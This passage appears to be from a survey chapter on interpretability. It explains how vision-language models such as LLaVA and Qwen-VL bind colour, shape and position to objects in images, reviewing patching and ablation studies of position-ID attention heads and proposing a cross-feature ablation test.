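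The tasks also differ from the one about the table and the phone, because "has daughter" links two people, each with a name and a label, while "orange" describes the table without introducing a second object. The model might treat a colour as one more thing linked to the table's label, or it might handle features differently from relations. A mosaic could test the first possibility by replacing the vectors at "table" with those at "lamp" from a prompt that describes a big green lamp. If features attach to labels, the lamp should become small and orange. That result would not show whether the size and colour are stored together, because both would follow the label whether they were in one vector or two.

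## Finding and describing objects in images

The word "orange" takes up one or a few positions in a text, but an orange table in a photograph can cover dozens, many of which show its colour. The binding problem therefore takes a different form in models that answer questions about images, and researchers have searched for the attention heads that deal with it.

### From patches to positions

A vision-language model connects an image-processing network, called the vision encoder, to a language model. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, describe LLaVA-1.5 as a simple example. It scales the image to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into a grid of 24 × 24 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a small network converts these vectors into a form the language model can read. The language model then receives 576 patch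 vectors, row by row, followed by the words of the question. In a grid W patches wide, the patch in row r and column c has the index

i = rW + c,

counting from zero, so vertical neighbours are 24 places apart. In the photographs that Schaumlöffel and colleagues used, an object covered about 8 per cent of the patches on average, or roughly 46 positions.

The vision encoder has no causal mask, so each patch vector can contain information from the whole image before the language model receives it, whereas a token's vector in text can only contain information from that token and earlier ones. A patch at the corner of an orange triangle also shows both a colour and part of an outline, so finding two features at one position is less remarkable than it would be in a sentence. Representing which patches belong to the same object is harder.

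*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) divides a patch vector into one part for attributes such as texture and shape, and a binding index that determines which other patches belong to the same object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* reports that the patch vectors of vision transformers together contain nearly all the binding information in a scene, while the single vector that summarizes the image contains less than half. A language model that receives every patch vector could therefore have most of the binding information it needs, but no single position has to contain it.

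### Position IDs and the heads that use them

In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave models an image of several coloured shapes and a description that left one out. If the image contains a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, and the text mentions only the first two, the model should continue with "green triangle".

They propose that models do this with position IDs, binding indices for where objects are in the image. Their account has three kinds of head, like the account of abstract rules by Yang and colleagues, which two of the same researchers worked on. ID retrieval heads operate at the words for an object the text has already described, and copy that object's position ID from its patches. ID selection heads operate at the last word and select the ID of an object the text has not described. Feature retrieval heads then use this ID to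 find the object's patches and copy its features.

To find the heads, the researchers used images with only two objects. Suppose an orange triangle is on the left, a purple one is on the right, and the text reads "There is an orange triangle and a". The correct next word is "purple". The table shows the expected effect of patching in a head's output from a run on a second image, and where the heads with the largest effects were in Qwen2-VL.

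| Second image | Words patched | Predicted answer | Kind of head | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles exchange places | "orange triangle" | orange | ID retrieval | 12–16 |
| Triangles exchange places | Last word | orange | ID selection | 18–19 |
| Purple triangle becomes pink | Last word | pink | Feature retrieval | 20–27 |

In the first test, the patched heads indicate that the text has already described the object on the right, so the model should select the one on the left and repeat "orange". In the second, the patch supplies the left position directly. In the third, "pink" can come only from the patch, because the original image contains nothing pink.

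The order of the layers fits the account. So do the attention patterns in an earlier version of the work, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, where the heads that select an ID attended mainly to the words for the previous object, and those that retrieve features attended to the target object's patches. However, the evidence for any single ID retrieval head is much weaker. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the strongest of these heads changed the logit difference by only about 0.16, compared with about 1.2 for ID selection and 3.5 for feature retrieval.

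The researchers repeated the mediation analysis in seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then showed the models computer-generated scenes of two coloured animals and changed the IDs by subtracting the average head output for one position and adding the average for the other. For all three kinds of head in all seven models, this made the model name the other animal's colour more than 79 per cent of the time. Each result is for the best combination of strength and number of heads, so a setting chosen in advance might do worse.

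In another intervention, the model had to name the colour of a specified shape while the researchers swapped two objects' position IDs in the keys at the objects' patches, changing nothing else. The values still contained each object's own colour, so a head that matched the first object's ID should copy the second object's colour. In the earlier version of the work, the swap succeeded in 93 to 99 per cent of cases in Qwen2-VL when applied in layers 21 to 28, and far less often in earlier layers. As in the text experiments on shared indices, the researchers measured only one feature afterwards.

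Assouel and colleagues also tested the IDs estimated on the description task with questions such as which colour is directly left of a given object. When they added the ID for the target position as the model answered, accuracy rose substantially in the five models that had room to improve. This shows that later components respond to the same ID in both tasks. It does not show that the models became better at working out spatial relations, because the added ID already specifies where the answer is.

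In the Qwen models, the IDs mostly represented an object's position relative to the other objects, not its position in the image. (The difference was smaller in LLaVA.) The IDs therefore resemble the ordering IDs that models use for lists, except that the order is spatial.

### Position information outside the object

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found a similar index at the last word but traced most of its content to the vision encoder. They tested five models on images of three objects in a row or column. In one experiment, they replaced the patch vectors for the left and right squares with vectors from another image, chosen so that each place kept its colour and only the position information changed.

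Swapping only the patches that showed the squares did not reliably change the model's answer, but swapping whole strips of the image, background included, made it choose the square on the other side. Information about the squares' order had therefore spread well beyond the patches that showed them.

The researchers then removed this information from the vision encoder's output vectors. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance, and swapping only the squares' patches now changed the answer in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B. The language model can apparently build its own index at the objects as a backup. This is compatible with the earlier key swap, which shows that changing the index at an object's patches can redirect a head, but not that the model keeps the index only there. Likewise, erasing an object's patches may not erase all of the model's information about the object.

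### Why shared features cause errors

Vision-language models make more binding errors when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues compared scenes in which every object had its own colour and shape with scenes that used every combination of a few colours and shapes, such as a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. In the scenes with shared features, the models' vectors represented object positions less accurately, at the words for objects already described and at the last word.

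The researchers attribute this to interference when the model retrieves an ID. Suppose a head searches for "red square", and a match on colour or on shape each adds 1 to the attention score. If no other object is red or square, the red square scores 2 and the other three score 0, so the red square receives 71 per cent of the attention. In the scene with shared features, the red circle and the blue square each score 1, so the red square's share falls to 53 per cent and the head copies a mixture of position IDs.

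This kind of interference occurs when separate matches for colour and shape are added together, even if the colour and shape are at the same position. A pure conjunctive code would avoid it, because the code for a red square would not partly match a red circle. The errors are therefore some evidence that the search doesn't use a clean conjunctive code, though they don't rule out a weak or noisy one.

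To test the connection causally, Assouel and colleagues recorded the average output of the ID selection heads for each position in scenes with distinct features. In scenes with shared features, they then replaced the heads' outputs with these averages.

| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, ID replaced | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
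| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Replacing the models' IDs with better ones corrected some errors in every model but closed at most half of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from imperfect replacement IDs or from later steps, such as retrieving the features. The replacement supplies the right position whatever caused the mistake, so it shows that something went wrong by the time the model selected an ID, but not that interference was the cause.

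### Removing heads that locate objects

In addition to these experiments, which changed what heads write, Assouel and colleagues ablated heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B by setting their outputs to zero. They tested the model on listing and counting three to eight coloured shapes, and ranked all 2,560 heads by their highest score on any of the three mediation tests. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent when they removed the top 250 heads, but was still close to 70 per cent when they removed the bottom 500.

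The heads clearly matter, but a score of zero suggests more than a loss of binding, because a model that guessed a number from three to eight would be right about one time in six. The ablation may have prevented the model from producing a sensible list or an answer in the required format, and ablating the lowest-scoring heads is a weak control for that kind of damage.

Two other studies ranked heads by a different method. Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked models either to draw a box around an object, which they call localization, or to identify which objects were present. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a very similar design to compare localization with answering questions about spatial relations, such as whether a mug is left of a bowl.

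Both experiments began with a photograph and a copy in which software had replaced the object with background. The researchers ran the model on the edited copy, but replaced one head's output at the words of the prompt with its output from the original. A head's score was the share of the lost performance that this restored. Liu and colleagues measured performance by the log-probability of the right answer. The researchers ranked heads by their average score over up to 50 pairs of images, then zero-ablated the top heads cumulatively. They summarized each accuracy curve by the area under it. A smaller area means that accuracy fell sooner.

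Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and InternVL-3.5 with 8 billion. Removing the top localization heads reduced localization accuracy much more than removing the same number of heads with scores near zero, which reduced it only slightly. Removing the heads for identifying objects also badly damaged localization. The researchers conclude that the models first identify an object and then determine its extent. But they measured only localization during these ablations, so the results don't show whether identification would survive the removal of localization heads, as it should if the two steps strictly follow that order.

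Liu and colleagues tested the same two LLaVA models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and measured accuracy on both tasks after each ablation. Accuracy on each task fell fastest when they removed the heads ranked highest for that task, but removing the localization heads also sharply lowered accuracy on relations. As a control, they removed the heads with scores closest to zero, which lowered accuracy much less. In another control, they removed the heads with the most negative scores, which had seemed to interfere with the right answer. Accuracy declined gradually instead of improving, so these heads were apparently not harmful in ordinary runs.

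The damage to relations is striking because the two rankings overlapped so little. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they shared 2 of their top 10 heads and 3 of their top 50. Two random sets of 50 from the model's 784 heads would also share about 3, so there is no sign of more overlap than chance below the very top. The localization and identification rankings overlapped much more, sharing 20 of their top 50 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

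### A shared encoding or a shared search

Liu and colleagues infer from the damage to both tasks that localization and relation judgements reuse shared object-grounded representations. They do not claim that these representations combine several features, and their results would not show it, because both tasks concern position and could depend on a representation that encodes only position.

The tasks could also share a step that finds the image patches showing the named object. To draw a box around the mug or say whether it is left of the bowl, a model has to connect the word "mug" to part of the image. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) identifies a few heads that consistently capture the location of the object named in the text. Removing such heads could impair answers to any question about the mug, even if different heads later retrieved its colour,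 size and position from separate representations. Position IDs could plausibly come from this step, since they work across tasks and contain no information about colour or shape.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how little the two tasks need to share after that. They replaced the patches that showed the target object with an average image vector, instead of replacing heads. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

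| Patches replaced | Localization of the target | Relation judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Target object | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| Target object and a one-patch margin | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| Random, as many as object and margin | 83.3% | 94.5% |

Losing the object's own patches ruined the bounding box but hardly affected performance on the relation task, perhaps because the surrounding patches still contained information about the object's position, as Cui and colleagues found. The relation task evidently didn't require a complete record of the object at its own patches. We can't use LLaVA-1.5-7B to confirm this, because it scored 24.8 per cent, about chance, when choosing among four relations with the image intact.

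Schaumlöffel and colleagues also found that an object's patches can act as a unit in a way that has little to do with combining features. When they copied patches from an object into a band around it, the predicted box grew to include the band. Shuffling the patches within an object barely changed the boxes in the LLaVA models. They suggest that patches jointly mark an object's extent regardless of their arrangement, which they call "containerization". The evidence is weaker for InternVL, where shuffling reduced localization accuracy from 72.6 to 37.7 per cent.

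### A test across two features

The method both studies used to rank heads can't distinguish a shared encoding from a shared search. Removing a mug from the photograph removes its colour, size, position and identity together. A head that restores the answer could carry any of these properties, or only help to find the mug.

To separate them, researchers could rank heads on a question about one feature, ablate the top-ranked ones and ask about another feature of the same object. Suppose one image shows a big orange triangle and a small green square, and a second is the same except that the triangle is blue. The researchers ask for the triangle's colour and rank heads by how far patching moves the answer from "orange" to "blue". A head that only finds the triangle should produce the same output for both images, so it should score near zero. The researchers then ablate the top heads and ask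 for the triangle's size.

The control heads should be as important to the model in general as the heads being tested. They could come from the same layers and be chosen so that removing them does as much damage to unrelated tasks, such as answering a question about a text. Heads with scores near zero don't meet this standard, because removing them may do little damage to anything. Mean ablation would again be safer than zero ablation.

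| Heads ablated | If heads carry colour and size separately | If the same heads carry both |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked on colour | Colour answers fail, size answers survive | Both fail |
| Needed to find the object | Both fail | Both fail |
| Matched for general importance | Similar, limited damage to both | Similar, limited damage to both |

Only the heads ranked on colour distinguish the two accounts. The researchers should also run the reverse test, ranking heads on size and then asking about colour, because damage in only one direction could mean that one step comes before the other.

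If the model still answered correctly about size, the heads would carry colour separately, but the patches might still encode both features together, because other heads could take the size from the same patches. Han and McClelland's ablations leave the same possibility open in text. If the model got both colour and size wrong, the shared heads might carry a joint encoding, or they might copy the two features in separate directions of the same output. Replacing their outputs with those from an image with a small triangle could show whether they carry the size at all.

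A good first experiment would be to remove the feature retrieval heads and test whether the model can still name the shape of the object whose colour it was asked for. Assouel and colleagues identified these heads by their effect on the colour word and have not reported the effect of removing them on naming shape.
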